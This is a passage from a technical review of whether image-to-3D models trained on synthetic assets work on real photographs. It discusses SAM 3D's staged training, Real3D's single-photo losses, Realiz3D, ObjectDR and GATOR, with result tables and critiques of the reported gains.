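|---|---|---|
| Synthetic assets | 82.8 | 42.3 |
| uCO3D | 63.9 | 68.9 |

Each generator had the lower FID on the kind of data it was trained on. Training on uCO3D lowered FID by 23% on real objects, and training on synthetic assets lowered it by 39% on synthetic ones. This is decent evidence for training on real footage to generate believable everyday objects such as shoes, though synthetic assets seem better for imaginary ones such as dragons.

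The result is weaker evidence about shape. The reference pictures for real objects are frames from uCO3D videos, with the same phone cameras, household lighting and cut-out method as the training videos, so a generator that made a perfectly shaped shoe in clean studio light would still lose points. Viewpoint probably doesn't explain the result, since Liu and colleagues rendered each output from the range of viewpoints found in the test set. Their 5,000 pictures, 50 per caption, show only 100 objects. They also report no generator trained on both sources, the mixture that did best in the original LRM experiments.

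The uCO3D paper also tests reconstruction from four views. Liu and colleagues pretrained one model on synthetic assets, then trained copies of it further on MVImgNet, CO3Dv2 or uCO3D. They did not include the synthetic-only model in this comparison. The table gives PSNR in decibels on two sets of real objects (higher is better).

| Further training on | Objects filmed | OmniObject3D | Stanford-ORB |
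|---|---|---|---|
| MVImgNet | about 220,000 | 23.4 | 24.5 |
| CO3Dv2 | about 40,000 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| uCO3D | about 170,000 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

MVImgNet, the largest collection, did worst, probably because its videos show only part of each object. CO3Dv2 nearly matched uCO3D on Stanford-ORB with less than a quarter as many objects. Full coverage of each object seems to matter more than the number of objects. The table doesn't include the pretrained model's score before training on real footage, so it can't show whether that footage helped or by how much.

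Two other papers compare the same model trained with and without real footage. *DMV3D* (2023) introduced a generator that uses a large reconstruction model to remove noise from several views of an object at once. Its developers trained one version on Objaverse alone and one on Objaverse plus MVImgNet, for 100,000 steps each, and tested both on Google Scanned Objects. Adding the real videos raised PSNR from 21.9 to 22.6 decibels, but FID got worse (27.8 to 30.0) and so did Chamfer distance (0.0378 to 0.0395). These differences are small. The test pictures are renderings of scans, so they lack the lighting and camera effects that a model would learn from real videos. The paper reports that the videos help with real photographs, but supports this only with example pictures.

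Zarzar, Monnier and colleagues (2025), in *Twinner*, tested on real photographs. Their model takes four views and predicts the object's shape, its materials and the light around it, so that someone can place the object in a new scene and light it correctly. Training such a model on video is awkward, because nobody has measured the materials of the filmed objects. Zarzar and colleagues get round this by predicting materials and light separately and combining them with the standard equation for reflected light:

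$$L_o=\int_\Omega\Big(k_d\frac{a}{\pi}+f_s\Big)\,L_i\,\langle\omega_i,n\rangle\,d\omega_i$$

Here $L_o$ is the light leaving a point on the surface towards the camera, and $L_i$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega_i$. The surface faces direction $n$ and has colour $a$, $k_d$ is a constant, and $f_s$ describes shiny reflections. The integral adds up light from all directions in front of the surface. Any difference between the resulting picture and the video frame is used to correct shape, materials and light together. The background of the video also helps, because a window seen behind the kettle in one frame lights the kettle in the others.

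The full model was trained on 140,000 artist-made assets, 10,000 random shapes made by LRM-Zero's method but with known materials and lighting, and the CO3Dv2 videos. The table gives results on the 14 objects in Stanford-ORB. PSNR is in decibels, and lower shape error is better.

| Training data | PSNR in new lighting | PSNR from new views | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 24.6 | 21.7 | 0.37 |
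| Without real videos | 23.9 | 21.4 | 0.30 |
| Without random shapes | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.74 |

The real videos cut the squared error in new lighting by about 14%. Overall shape came out slightly worse with them, though with 14 objects that could be chance. The random shapes mattered more, since the shape error doubled without them. That may be because they are the only training data with known lighting, which Zarzar and colleagues describe as crucial for stable training.

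Both comparisons fit the earlier distinction between visible and hidden surfaces. With four good views, synthetic training is largely enough for shape, and training on real footage teaches the model how light behaves on real surfaces.

### Pasting renderings into photographs

All of these tests show the object on its own, but in an ordinary photograph it may be partly hidden, like a kettle behind a jug on a crowded worktop. SAM 3D takes such a photograph and a mask marking the object of interest. It uses a close-up of the object and the whole picture, which often helps to identify a mostly hidden object.

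Its training began, as usual, with synthetic objects. Chen and colleagues rendered 2.7 million meshes from 24 viewpoints each, which gave about 65 million pictures of single centred objects. They removed flat sheets, tiny specks and objects with stray fragments.

The next stage put synthetic objects into real surroundings. Chen and colleagues call this render-and-paste and describe three versions in their supplement.

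- **Flying occlusions.** The software draws two random assets onto a photograph, one partly in front of the other. The target is usually the rear object, of which between 10% and 90% is visible, and the model has to produce all of it. In a third of the pictures the target is the front object, so that the model doesn't learn to assume that something is always hidden. Nothing ties the assets to the scene, so a kettle may float above a beach. There are about 55 million of these samples, made with 11 million photographs.
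- **Random swaps.** The software erases an object from a photograph, fills in the gap, and puts a random asset of about the same size in the same place. It estimates how far away every pixel is, so a jug that stood in front of the old object also covers part of the new one. It keeps the picture only if the object seems to rest on something or has at least a tenth of its outline covered, because these cues help to judge size and distance. There are about 6 million of these.
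- **Matched swaps.** The software replaces a real object with a rendering of the shape that a person chose for it, in the same pose. There are about 400,000, and Chen and colleagues used them only to train the part of the model that predicts surface colour.

The pasted object is a digital asset, so its full shape is known exactly. The photograph supplies only the surroundings. This stage therefore teaches the model about clutter and partial views without any 3D labels for real objects, but the objects it learns to reconstruct are still synthetic.

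### People choosing shapes for real objects

To train on real kettles, Chen and colleagues needed a 3D shape for each one. Few people can model a kettle, but almost anyone can look at several candidate shapes and choose the one that best matches a photograph. The work went as follows:

1. **Pick an object.** Annotators outlined objects in pictures from the web, household videos, head-mounted cameras, food photographs and driving scenes. This took about 10 seconds per object. The selection began with simple rigid things such as balls, moved on to tools and buildings, and ended with animals, people and clothing.
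2. **Choose a shape.** Annotators saw two candidates at a time and kept the better one until they had gone through all of them, usually six to ten. They then judged whether the winner was good enough. This took about 80 seconds.
3. **Place it in the scene.** Software estimated the distance of every pixel and drew the visible scene as a cloud of points. Annotators moved, turned and resized the shape until it fitted. This took about 150 seconds.

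Some candidates were existing assets that software retrieved from the pretraining collection because they resembled the photograph or its description. Others came from text-to-3D and image-to-3D models, including SAM 3D. SAM 3D's share grew as the model improved, eventually reaching about 80% of the annotated data.

For some objects, no candidate was good enough. Chen and colleagues sent a small share of these to professional artists, who modelled them by hand. The team chose objects that were small, transparent, heavily occluded or complicated in shape, and grouped similar ones so that artists didn't model the same kind of object repeatedly.

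The project produced about 3.14 million shapes good enough for training, 1.23 million placements and more than 7 million choices between pairs. At 80 seconds each, choosing 3.14 million shapes would take one person about 35 working years. Scanning and filming a set the size of TRELLIS-500K would take more than twice as long and produce about a sixth as many shapes. However, annotators can only reject a bad shape, not repair it.

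Chen and colleagues then trained SAM 3D on the chosen shapes, and after that on the artists' shapes. They also used the rejected candidates, through a method called direct preference optimisation. Let $e^w$ be the model's flow-matching error on the shape that the annotator preferred, and $e^l$ its error on the one that lost. The subscript $\theta$ marks the model in training and $\text{ref}$ a frozen copy of it from before this step. The loss is

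$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls when the model gets better than its copy at producing the preferred shape, or worse at producing the rejected one. The purpose is to teach qualities such as symmetry and closed surfaces, which people notice at once but the ordinary training loss hardly registers.

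### How much each stage added

Chen and colleagues scored the model on SA-3DAO, the set of 1,000 artist reconstructions from photographs, after each stage of training. The shares below show how much of the total improvement since pretraining came from each stage.

| After adding | F-score | Share of gain | Chamfer distance | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated renderings (pretraining) | 0.135 | | 0.104 | |
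| Pasted renderings | 0.171 | 36% | 0.076 | 43% |
| Shapes chosen by annotators | 0.203 | 32% | 0.058 | 29% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.216 | 13% | 0.050 | 13% |
| Artists' shapes | 0.233 | 18% | 0.045 | 8% |
| Second preference optimisation | 0.234 | 1% | 0.040 | 7% |

Pasted renderings account for about 36% of the gain in F-score, and the stages that used photographs of real objects account for the rest. The share from pasted renderings is 43% for Chamfer distance and voxel overlap, and 49% for earth mover's distance. So between a third and a half of the improvement came without any 3D labels for real objects.

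The comparison with other models favours pasting even more. After pretraining alone, SAM 3D had a lower F-score than all six of its rivals, including TRELLIS, though it had trained on about five times as many assets as TRELLIS. After training on the pasted renderings, it beat all six on all four measures. Its F-score of 0.171 was slightly higher than the best rival's 0.163, and its Chamfer distance, where lower is better, was 0.076 against 0.084. This suggests that rival models do badly on SA-3DAO partly because they learned from pictures of single objects on blank backgrounds, and that a developer can fix this with a renderer and a stock of photographs.

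Pasting may not account for all of the gain from that step. The same stage also gave the model the whole photograph as an additional input, included some computer-generated rooms, and roughly doubled the total amount of training, any of which could have contributed.

The stages with real photographs made up about 15% of the shape model's training, measured in tokens (the small units of data that a transformer processes), but brought more than half of the later gain on every measure, according to figures in Chen and colleagues' supplement. Chen and colleagues argue that the synthetic stages made this possible by reducing the number of labelled photographs the model needed. They didn't report results for a version trained on the photographs alone, so these figures don't show how well real data would work without synthetic data.

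The order of the stages also affects their shares, because whichever stage comes first can fix the easiest errors. The artists' shapes might have had a share above 18% if they had come before the annotators' choices. A separate table in the supplement is meant to show what happens when one stage is left out, but two of its three rows exactly repeat scores from the table above, under labels that don't fit. For example, the row for a model "without" the artists' shapes matches the model that had stopped after the annotators' choices, before any preference optimisation. The cumulative scores are therefore the safer guide.

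Real photographs seem to matter more for surface colour than for shape, which agrees with what Twinner found with video. In preference tests for colour, people chose the version trained with pasted renderings over the previous one 60.7% of the time. They chose the next version, trained on annotated photographs, over that one 66.9% of the time, and the version after preference optimisation over the photograph-trained one 66.4% of the time. If the odds multiply, as an Elo rating assumes, the three steps together give odds of about 6:1, and pasting accounts for roughly a quarter of the Elo gain. Even the pasted stage used some human labels, because the matched swaps depend on shapes that annotators had already chosen.

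### Trying fifty times

Food is hard for the model. A plate of noodles, for example, has a complicated shape, and most attempts to annotate one fail. Food made up only 4% of the successful annotations in the ordinary process.

Chen and colleagues used SAM 3D to generate 50 shapes for each object that had failed. That is too many for a person to compare, so another model compared them in a knockout tournament and the winner went to annotators. This recovered 86.8% of the failures. Food made up 36% of the recovered objects.

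The recovery rate says something about what the model could already do. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If attempts are independent and all the objects are equally hard, an 86.8% chance of at least one good shape in 50 attempts means that about 1 attempt in 25 succeeds. Two attempts would then produce a good shape only 8% of the time. The model could already produce the right shape, but rarely did. Training on the good attempts makes them more common.

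Further training on the recovered shapes helped a little. It reduced Chamfer distance by about 10% on a set of unusual objects held out from training, by 4% on kitchen videos and by 2% on SA-3DAO, where the F-score stayed at 0.26. When Chen and colleagues added more ordinary annotation without enlarging the other stages, the gains became smaller and smaller.

Repeated attempts can't help with objects whose shape the model never produces. Artists were the only source of new information for those objects, which may be why their fairly small set of shapes still accounted for 18% of the gain in F-score.

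### What people preferred

On real photographs, people preferred SAM 3D's objects to those of earlier models by about 5:1, and its complete scenes by about 6:1. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 varied objects from SA-1B, a large photograph collection, and 1,000 partly hidden objects from MetaCLIP, a collection of web images. They also used 1,000 pictures from LVIS, each with 10 to 30 objects.

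SA-1B and MetaCLIP also supplied training photographs, so SAM 3D may have had an advantage on two of the three test sets, though probably a small one. When annotators compared only surface colours, its lead was at least as large on LVIS as on the other two, and Chen and colleagues chose LVIS to test unfamiliar pictures. The larger uncertainty is that the rival models are designed for a clean picture of one object. SAM 3D's 5:1 win on crowded photographs shows that it handles them far better, but not that training on photographs improved its knowledge of shape by that much. On ISO3D's clean, AI-generated pictures, SAM 3D and its rivals had nearly equal automatic scores.

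Training on real scenes also improved placement, which models can't learn from isolated objects. Chen and colleagues counted a placement as correct if the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces was under a tenth of the object's diameter. On Aria Digital Twin, a set of indoor recordings with accurate 3D data, SAM 3D was right 77% of the time, compared with 2% for MIDI, another model that predicts shape and position together. A fairer comparison is with a pipeline that generates the shape with Hunyuan3D-2.0 and finds its position with a separate program, which was right 60% of the time. When the same program positioned SAM 3D's own shapes, it was right 65% of the time, so most of SAM 3D's lead over the pipeline comes from predicting position along with shape.

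### Was it the photographs?

Training on real photographs introduced hidden parts, clutter, real light, new kinds of object and people's judgement about what looks right, all at once. The experiments therefore don't fully support the conclusion that the photographs themselves fixed what synthetic data got wrong.

Training examples with hidden parts and clutter can be made without real objects. The pasted renderings included both, and adding them brought the largest single gain on all four shape measures. More of them, or more realistic ones, might have produced some of the later gain from annotated photographs, but it's impossible to tell how much from the cumulative scores.

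Real light and surfaces matter for some models. *SceneTransporter* (2026) describes a system that generates a whole scene as separate objects. The system was trained only on synthetic data and did noticeably worse on raw photographs. Its developers used an image-editing model based on GPT-5 to redraw each photograph in the style of a 3D rendering while keeping every object in place, and the results improved on a range of indoor and outdoor scenes. Since the objects and their arrangement stayed the same, the change in appearance probably caused the improvement. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures without scores, and the editing model may also have reduced blur or clutter.

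Synthetic data can supply some of this variety too. Chen and colleagues tested ways of altering the training pictures for surface colour, and varying the direction and strength of the light on the rendered objects helped most. This taught the model to remove shadows and highlights instead of painting them onto the object.

The effect of adding new kinds of object is harder to isolate. Chen and colleagues extended the training photographs to rare categories, and the work on food suggests that this helped. But they report one score for all of SA-3DAO, so it isn't clear whether the gains came from rare objects or from common ones such as chairs.

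Human judgement also improved the results. The two rounds of preference optimisation used no new shapes, only people's choices between shapes that SAM 3D had generated. Together they account for 14% of the gain in F-score and 20% of the gain in Chamfer distance. Both scores compare the output with meshes made by artists, so the gains show more than the annotators' approval. However, the artists filled in the unseen sides with the same common-sense preference for symmetry as the annotators, so the scores partly reflect that shared preference.

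The source of its training shapes limits what SAM 3D can show about synthetic data. The candidate shapes were mostly synthetic assets or the output of models that had learned 3D from such assets, including SAM 3D itself. Annotators accepted millions of these shapes as good matches for objects in real photographs. For most objects, then, the photographs taught the model which of its shapes goes with which picture, and only the artists' set added shapes from outside. That counts against the idea that training on toys and game props leaves a model unable to represent real objects. However, errors common to all the candidates, such as overly smooth backs, could pass through annotation into the next version.

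Training on photographs also didn't remove every weakness. *Reconstruction by Generation* (2026) introduces a competing model, RecGen, and compares it with SAM 3D on objects partly hidden behind other things. On one test, SAM 3D's combined error in shape and position rose from 0.059 for objects that were almost fully visible to 0.092 for objects that were 40% to 70% hidden. RecGen's error rose from 0.030 to 0.044. The proportional increases were similar, at 56% and 47%, but SAM 3D's error was about twice as large in both cases. The paper attributes RecGen's lead partly to training with real depth sensors, which measure distance directly instead of estimating it from the picture.

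Unusual viewpoints cause a different failure. When Kiruga and colleagues gave SAM 3D renderings of ShapeNet objects in arbitrary orientations, it produced shapes that were flattened, distorted or missing parts. The shapes held up when the objects were in familiar positions. The image scores barely differ (16.0 decibels in familiar orientations and 16.2 in unusual ones) because SAM 3D reproduced the colours poorly in both cases, so the evidence for the failure rests on selected examples. SAM 3D had trained on such views, since the pasted renderings included objects turned at random. Later training on photographs may have weakened its ability to handle them, because people photograph most things the right way up, but the comparison tested only the finished model, so the effect of that training is unknown.

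## Can the gap be narrowed without 3D labels for real photographs?

Meta's annotators made millions of decisions to match 3D shapes to photographs for SAM 3D, and few developers can afford to do the same. Several teams have tried cheaper methods. One trains the model on photographs without 3D labels, and the others change the training images, the model or the user's photograph. These methods work fairly well for surface appearance and clutter. Training on photographs is the only one that exposes the model to real shapes missing from its synthetic training objects, but it can check the model's output only on the side visible in the photograph.

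### Checking a prediction against one photograph

*Real3D* starts from a version of TripoSR, a large reconstruction model, trained on renderings of about 260,000 Objaverse assets. It continues the training with batches that are half renderings and half ordinary photographs. The usual loss needs several views of an object, which the renderings provide. Each photograph has only one view, so *Real3D* uses three other losses for the photographs.

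The simplest method renders the model's output from the photograph's camera position and compares the render with the photograph. Because it checks only one view, a flat cut-out of a kettle would pass. On CO3D's real videos, adding this comparison raised PSNR only from 18.44 to 18.60 decibels and left LPIPS unchanged, so the model probably learned more realistic colours but not better shapes.

Another loss sends the model out and back. The model turns the photograph $I$ into a 3D object $T$ and renders it from a camera turned by $\Phi$. It then treats this rendering as a new photograph, builds another object from it, and renders that one from the original camera:

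$$T=\mathrm{LRM}(I),\qquad \hat I=\pi(T,\Phi),\qquad \dot I=\pi\big(\mathrm{LRM}(\hat I),\,\Phi^{-1}\big)$$

Here $\pi(T,\Phi)$ is the picture of $T$ after the turn. The loss is the difference between $\dot I$ and the real photograph $I$, measured by MSE and LPIPS. If the first object were a flat cut-out, a camera at its side would see only a thin strip, and the model could hardly rebuild the kettle from that.

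The developers had to weaken this check. When they let corrections flow through the whole loop, the model lowered the loss without improving its shapes, and PSNR fell to 17.8 decibels, one decibel below the same model without the loop. They therefore correct only the return trip. The loop then produces ordinary training pairs, with the model's own rendering as the input and a real photograph from another angle as the target. Because inaccurate renderings make poor training pairs, the turns start at 15 degrees or less, where the renderings are most accurate, and grow to 90 degrees during training.

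The loop checks its output only against the side shown in the photograph, so it can't catch every mistake. If the model gives every kettle a flat back, it can still rebuild the front from its side view of the flat-backed kettle, and the loss stays low. A photograph of a similar kettle from behind could correct the mistake, but such photographs are probably less common.

The last loss compares meaning instead of pixels. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, turns a picture into features, and the loss rewards new views whose features resemble those of the photograph. Applying it to every new view made the model copy the front of the object onto its other sides, and PSNR fell from 18.6 to 17.9 decibels. The developers got a small gain by applying it only to the least similar of four views and by excluding views more than 120 degrees from the photograph's, since the back of an object may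 look different.

| Losses on photographs | PSNR on CO3D | LPIPS on CO3D |
|---|---|---|
| None (synthetic training only) | 18.44 | 0.127 |
| Same view | 18.60 | 0.127 |
| Same view and CLIP | 18.81 | 0.125 |
| Same view, CLIP and loop | 19.18 | 0.119 |

The choice of photographs mattered about as much as the losses. The developers began with more than 3 million pictures of objects and kept 300,000 in which nothing covers the object. Software outlines each object, estimates the distance of every pixel, and compares points just inside the outline with points just outside it. If the inside point is farther away, something is covering the object. Training on all the pictures gave less than half of the gain (18.79 decibels, against 19.18 with the filtered set). The filter improves the training, but it also removes the partly hidden objects that make ordinary photographs difficult.

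On three test sets with true second views, Real3D scored 0.72 to 0.74 decibels higher than TripoSR with the same synthetic training, which is about 16% less squared error. Chamfer distance fell from 0.321 to 0.275. Real3D also reports scores on photographs without a second view, but these are weaker evidence. One uses the same out-and-back loop as the training loss, and another measures similarity with CLIP, which training also used, so both favour Real3D.

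They also compared their gain with the gain from training on videos of objects. OpenLRM, a public copy of LRM, improved by 0.3 to 0.5 decibels on the same three test sets when its training included 260,000 MVImgNet videos. Single photographs therefore seem to help more than video, and with far fewer pictures. But the two gains come from different base models, so part of the difference may not be due to the data. The gain from video is also much smaller than the 3.5 decibels that Hong and colleagues measured for the original LRM, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the model and the test.

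### Separating a realistic look from 3D control

Training an image generator on renderings, as in Instant3D, also tends to make its pictures look like renderings. *Realiz3D* (Sobol, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training data. Because only renderings come with instructions about viewpoint or geometry, the model learns to associate those instructions with a synthetic look.

Their remedy is to give the model a separate switch for the look before it learns to follow instructions. At each block of the network they add a small correction to the features $X$:

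$$\tilde X = X + W_{\text{left}}W_{\text{right}}\,e_{\text{domain}}$$

The vector $e_{\text{domain}}$ has one value for "real" and another for "synthetic", and the two matrices are narrow, so the correction has few parameters. Training then has two stages:

1. The team freezes the image generator and trains only the switch, on realistic and rendered pictures without any instructions.
2. The team freezes the switch and trains the generator. Renderings, now with instructions, run in synthetic mode and teach it to follow viewpoint and geometry. Realistic pictures run in real mode and change mostly the later layers, which control fine detail.

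A user can then combine real mode with instructions, a pairing that never occurs in the training data. Sobol and colleagues also run the early layers and the noisiest steps in synthetic mode, because these set the overall structure.

The team had the original image generator draw the realistic pictures from descriptions of its 120,000 synthetic assets, so the method recovers realism that the generator already had and adds no new data from the real world.

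Sobol and colleagues tested it on 40 objects from Sketchfab. In one task the model paints a given shape, and in the other it generates four views from a sentence. They measured how well the views agree by placing them on a 3D object, rendering it again and computing PSNR. They measured realism by comparing the results with 168 ImageNet photographs of similar things using KID, a metric similar to FID that works better with small samples. KID is multiplied by 1,000 in the table, and lower is better.

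| Method | Painting: agreement | Painting: KID | From text: agreement | From text: KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings only | 25.8 | 43.1 | 19.7 | 36.3 |
| Renderings and realistic pictures | 25.6 | 41.1 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| LoRA (small add-on layers) | 21.9 | 32.4 | 17.5 | 26.4 |
| Linear adapters (small add-on layers) | 22.5 | 37.2 | 18.1 | 25.6 |
| SDEdit (add noise, then redraw) | 22.2 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 26.3 |
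| Domain Adapter | 25.6 | 40.8 | 19.3 | 30.8 |
| Spatial Adapter | 24.9 | 39.3 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| Domain Switcher, trained jointly | 23.2 | 33.5 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Domain Switcher, trained in two stages | 24.9 | 35.0 | 18.6 | 30.3 |
| TRELLIS, from text | | | | 44.1 |
| Realiz3D | 24.8 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 17.1 |

Simply mixing realistic pictures into the training hardly helped. Realiz3D cut KID by about a third when painting a shape and by half when working from text. However, agreement fell by about a decibel in painting, which means 25% more squared error, and by somewhat less from text. Part of that drop may come from the measure, because smooth, plain surfaces score higher on agreement than fur does.

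The result depended on the order of training. When the team trained the switch and the generator together, KID in the painting task stayed at 42.4, almost the same as for renderings alone.

The test used only forty objects, and neither measure compares the generated shapes with true ones. Realiz3D also can't start from a photograph, so it can make a cat from the text "a fluffy cat" but not a 3D copy of someone's own cat. Sobol and colleagues designed it for instructions that look the same in synthetic and real images, such as text and geometry, whereas a photograph carries its own realistic look.

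### Repainting the renderings

Other teams vary the synthetic inputs instead of changing the model, a method from robotics called domain randomisation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an object detector that learned from simulated images with simple random textures and then worked on real scenes. According to *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), enough variety makes the real world look like one more variation. *Domain-Adaptive Single-View 3D Reconstruction* (2018) took a different approach, training a model so that its internal features for photographs and renderings became hard to tell apart.

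Cho, Youwang and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Centric Domain Randomization for 3D Shape Reconstruction in the Wild*, brought modern image generators to this idea. Their method, ObjectDR, produces each training picture as follows:

1. Software renders a 3D shape, say a chair, as an ordinary picture and as a depth map, which records the distance of each pixel.
2. ControlNet, an image generator that follows a depth map, paints the chair from a random phrase such as "a red wood chair". It starts from a noisy copy of the rendering, which helps to keep the outline in place.
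3. Software discards the picture if the painted outline overlaps the true one by less than 95%.
4. An image generator draws a background from a random word such as "tundra", and software places the chair on it.

The shape behind each picture is still known. When Cho and colleagues had the generator paint the chair and its surroundings together, the overlap between the painted outlines and the true ones fell to about 0.90. Painting the chair and its surroundings separately raised it to 0.99.

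The paper's abstract reports results 23.6% better than with high-quality renderings. The figure is for chairs only, tested on Pix3D, a set of 10,000 real photographs with matching 3D shapes. The network was AtlasNet, a small, older reconstruction model, trained only on synthetic pictures.

| Training pictures of chairs | Number of pictures | Chamfer distance (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality renderings | 1× | 18.3 |
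| Repainted by ObjectDR | 1× | 17.0 |
| Repainted by ObjectDR | 2× | 14.8 |

With equal numbers of pictures, repainting lowered the error by only 7%. The headline figure compares twice as many repainted pictures with the original number of renderings, and it divides the difference by the smaller error. Dividing by the original error gives a reduction of 19%. Cho and colleagues make a fair argument for doubling, since an image generator can make new pictures without new textures or lighting files. But they didn't test twice as many renderings, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from repainting and how much from the extra pictures.

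A broader test with beds, chairs, sofas and tables gives better support. A network trained only on plain renderings of ShapeNet objects had an average error of 36.6 on Pix3D. Training on ObjectDR's repainted pictures of the same objects lowered the error to 27.1, slightly better than the 28.2 of a network trained only on Pix3D's own photographs. But the network trained on photographs did better on chairs and sofas, while the one trained on repainted pictures did better on beds and tables. After further training on real photographs, the advantage of ObjectDR's pictures over high-quality renderings shrank to about 5%.

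In a later version, *Robust 3D Shape Reconstruction in Zero-Shot from a Single Image*, Cho, Youwang and colleagues (2024) added objects that cover part of the target. They rendered more than a million pictures from the same 94,000 shapes as ZeroShape, an earlier model. On Pix3D, their model reached an F-score of 39.1 out of 100, compared with 33.6 for ZeroShape, even when ZeroShape had two extra networks to cut out the object and fill in its hidden parts. Since the shapes were the same, the gain came from the pictures and the new network design. Removing the covering objects and the part of the network that detects them lowered the score by about 2 points.

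The generator repaints each view of an object separately, so a front painted as red wood may not match the back. These pictures can train a model to predict an object's shape from a photograph, but they don't provide a correct surface colour for the whole object, and they don't suit a reconstruction model that learns by comparing several views.

### Building cluttered scenes

The strongest results on real captures come from GATOR, whose own training used no photographs. Wu, Birchfield and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA and Simon Fraser University, built it on TRELLIS.2. It takes one or more casual pictures of an object in its surroundings, along with masks, camera poses and depth that other software can estimate.

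Their training scenes are cluttered, rather than showing a single object on a white background. Software picks 8 to 16 objects from a pool of about 980,000 assets, scales them by a factor of 0.6 to 3, and drops them onto the ground or onto one another. Virtual cameras circle the pile or move past it at human height, with varying tilt and random lighting. The team made about 199,000 such scenes and added about 44,000 furnished interiors from other collections. It also added errors to the poses, depth and masks, because the software that estimates them for real pictures makes mistakes. The training target is always the complete object, even when only a corner of it is visible.

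Wu and colleagues tested GATOR on two kinds of real capture. The tabletop sets (LM-O, HB and HANDAL) contain household objects and tools with full reference shapes, and each model could use four views. The indoor set contains 229 objects from 49 rooms in ScanNet++, a collection of scanned interiors, with one to ten views per object. They express Chamfer distance as a fraction of the object's diameter and compute the F-score with a tolerance of 2% of the diameter.

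| Method | Tabletop: Chamfer | Tabletop: F-score | Indoor: Chamfer | Indoor: F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATOR | 0.009 | 0.904 | 0.031 | 0.603 |
| GPT-6-Astra, building from scratch | 0.016 | 0.773 | 0.033 | 0.581 |
| Pixal3D | 0.018 | 0.780 | 0.052 | 0.475 |
| MV-SAM3D | 0.019 | 0.687 | 0.042 | 0.493 |
| RecGen (at most two views) | 0.021 | 0.666 | 0.041 | 0.540 |

The most informative comparison is with MV-SAM3D, which adapts SAM 3D, a model whose training included human-labelled photographs, to use several views. GATOR's tabletop error is about half as large. This is good evidence that training on synthetic scenes can work well for real rigid objects, but the comparison is uneven because GATOR trained with several views from the start, while MV-SAM3D had no further training for its new task.

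GATOR also relies on more than its training scenes. GPT-6-Astra, a general model from OpenAI, spends up to ten minutes repairing each generated mesh by writing scripts for the modelling program Blender. This improves surface colour more than shape, and even without it, GATOR beat every rival 3D generator on geometry on the tabletop sets. The image encoders were trained on photographs, and some of the assets are scans of real objects. On LM-O and HB, the model also received distances from a depth sensor.

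Clutter in the training scenes is a plausible reason for the success, but Wu and colleagues didn't test its effect separately. Their experiments add parts of the network one at a time and keep the training data fixed. On HANDAL, the simplest version had a Chamfer distance of 0.010, against 0.007 for the full system, so most of the accuracy comes from something other than the new parts, which could be the cluttered scenes, the depth input or the TRELLIS.2 starting point. SAM 3D's gain from pasting renderings into photographs is still better evidence that clutter itself matters.

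GATOR's error on indoor objects is more than three times its tabletop error. Some of the indoor error may come from the reference shapes, which are partial scans, so correctly completing the back of an object can count as a mistake. The indoor captures also rely entirely on estimated masks, depth and poses.

### Making the photograph look synthetic

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and alter its input. *SceneTransporter*, for example, used an image editor to restyle photographs as renderings. Without scores, we don't know how large the effect is or how often the restyling makes the results worse.

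If the effect is real, a model that builds a better armchair from the redrawn picture could already build that armchair, and appearance shift kept it from doing so from the photograph. For such objects, the model lacks a link between real surfaces and the shapes it knows, which ObjectDR's training is also meant to provide.

Redrawing a photograph can't make up for a kind of shape the generator never learned. A fern redrawn as a cartoon still has hundreds of curling leaves. The edit changes the appearance $a$ but not the shape $s$, so a shape with $p(s)$ near zero stays out-of-distribution. The edit might even replace the fern with a simpler plant, and the result would look cleaner but match the photograph less.

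The edit can also remove details the user wanted. If the redrawn kettle has no scratches or tarnish, the 3D asset won't have them either. Outlines may shift too, as they did when Cho and colleagues used a generator to paint a whole scene at once, though newer editors probably preserve them better.

SceneTransporter focuses on a problem that restyling doesn't address. Generators that build a scene from separate parts often split one object across several parts or build the same surface twice. SceneTransporter attributes this to a shortage of training scenes with labelled parts, and changes the generation process itself so that each patch of the picture contributes to only one part.

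### Which shift each method addresses

The tests above use different objects, measures and base models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. But the methods clearly differ in which of the three shifts they can reduce.

| Method | Appearance | Shape | Capture conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real3D | real surfaces and light | new objects, visible side only | photographers' viewpoints, but no hidden parts |
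| Realiz3D | realistic output | none | none |
| ObjectDR | random surfaces | none | random backgrounds, with covering objects in the later version |
| GATOR | random light | none beyond its asset pool | clutter, hidden parts, odd viewpoints, faulty poses |
| Restyling | photograph made to look rendered | none | perhaps less blur and clutter |

The shape column is nearly empty because most of these methods reuse existing modelled or scanned shapes. This does little harm in tabletop tests, which use familiar kinds of tools and household goods. For objects missing from the asset collections, a developer needs either photographs, as in Real3D, or new assets.

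Some of the methods could work together, but not all combine easily. GATOR's scenes keep the artists' original materials because the model also learns surface colour, so its training pictures have to match the colours it should produce. Repainting those scenes with an image generator would break the match. A developer could still use repainted pictures for the stages that learn only shape, since GATOR already trains shape and surface separately.

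## Do they work on people?

Image-to-3D models usually produce a believable figure from a clean, front-facing picture of a clothed person. They do worse on hands, faces and anything the picture doesn't show. The best tests use renderings of scanned people, so the evidence on ordinary snapshots is still mostly example pictures.

People are harder to generate than objects such as kettles, partly because they move. Movement breaks the still-scene assumption behind structure from motion, so a casual video of a person makes poor training data. Research groups instead scan people or film them in studios where many cameras fire at once, and both methods are slow. *HumanNOVA* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual size of a human dataset at a few thousand people, against 800,000 assets in Objaverse. People also take many different poses and wear clothes that hide the shape underneath. Viewers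 know faces and hands so well that they notice errors there that they would miss on a kettle.

Objaverse contains tens of thousands of human figures, but many of them probably have skin that looks like a statue's or a game character's. Can a generator trained on such figures reproduce a real person in a real jacket?

### Three generators and 290 scanned people

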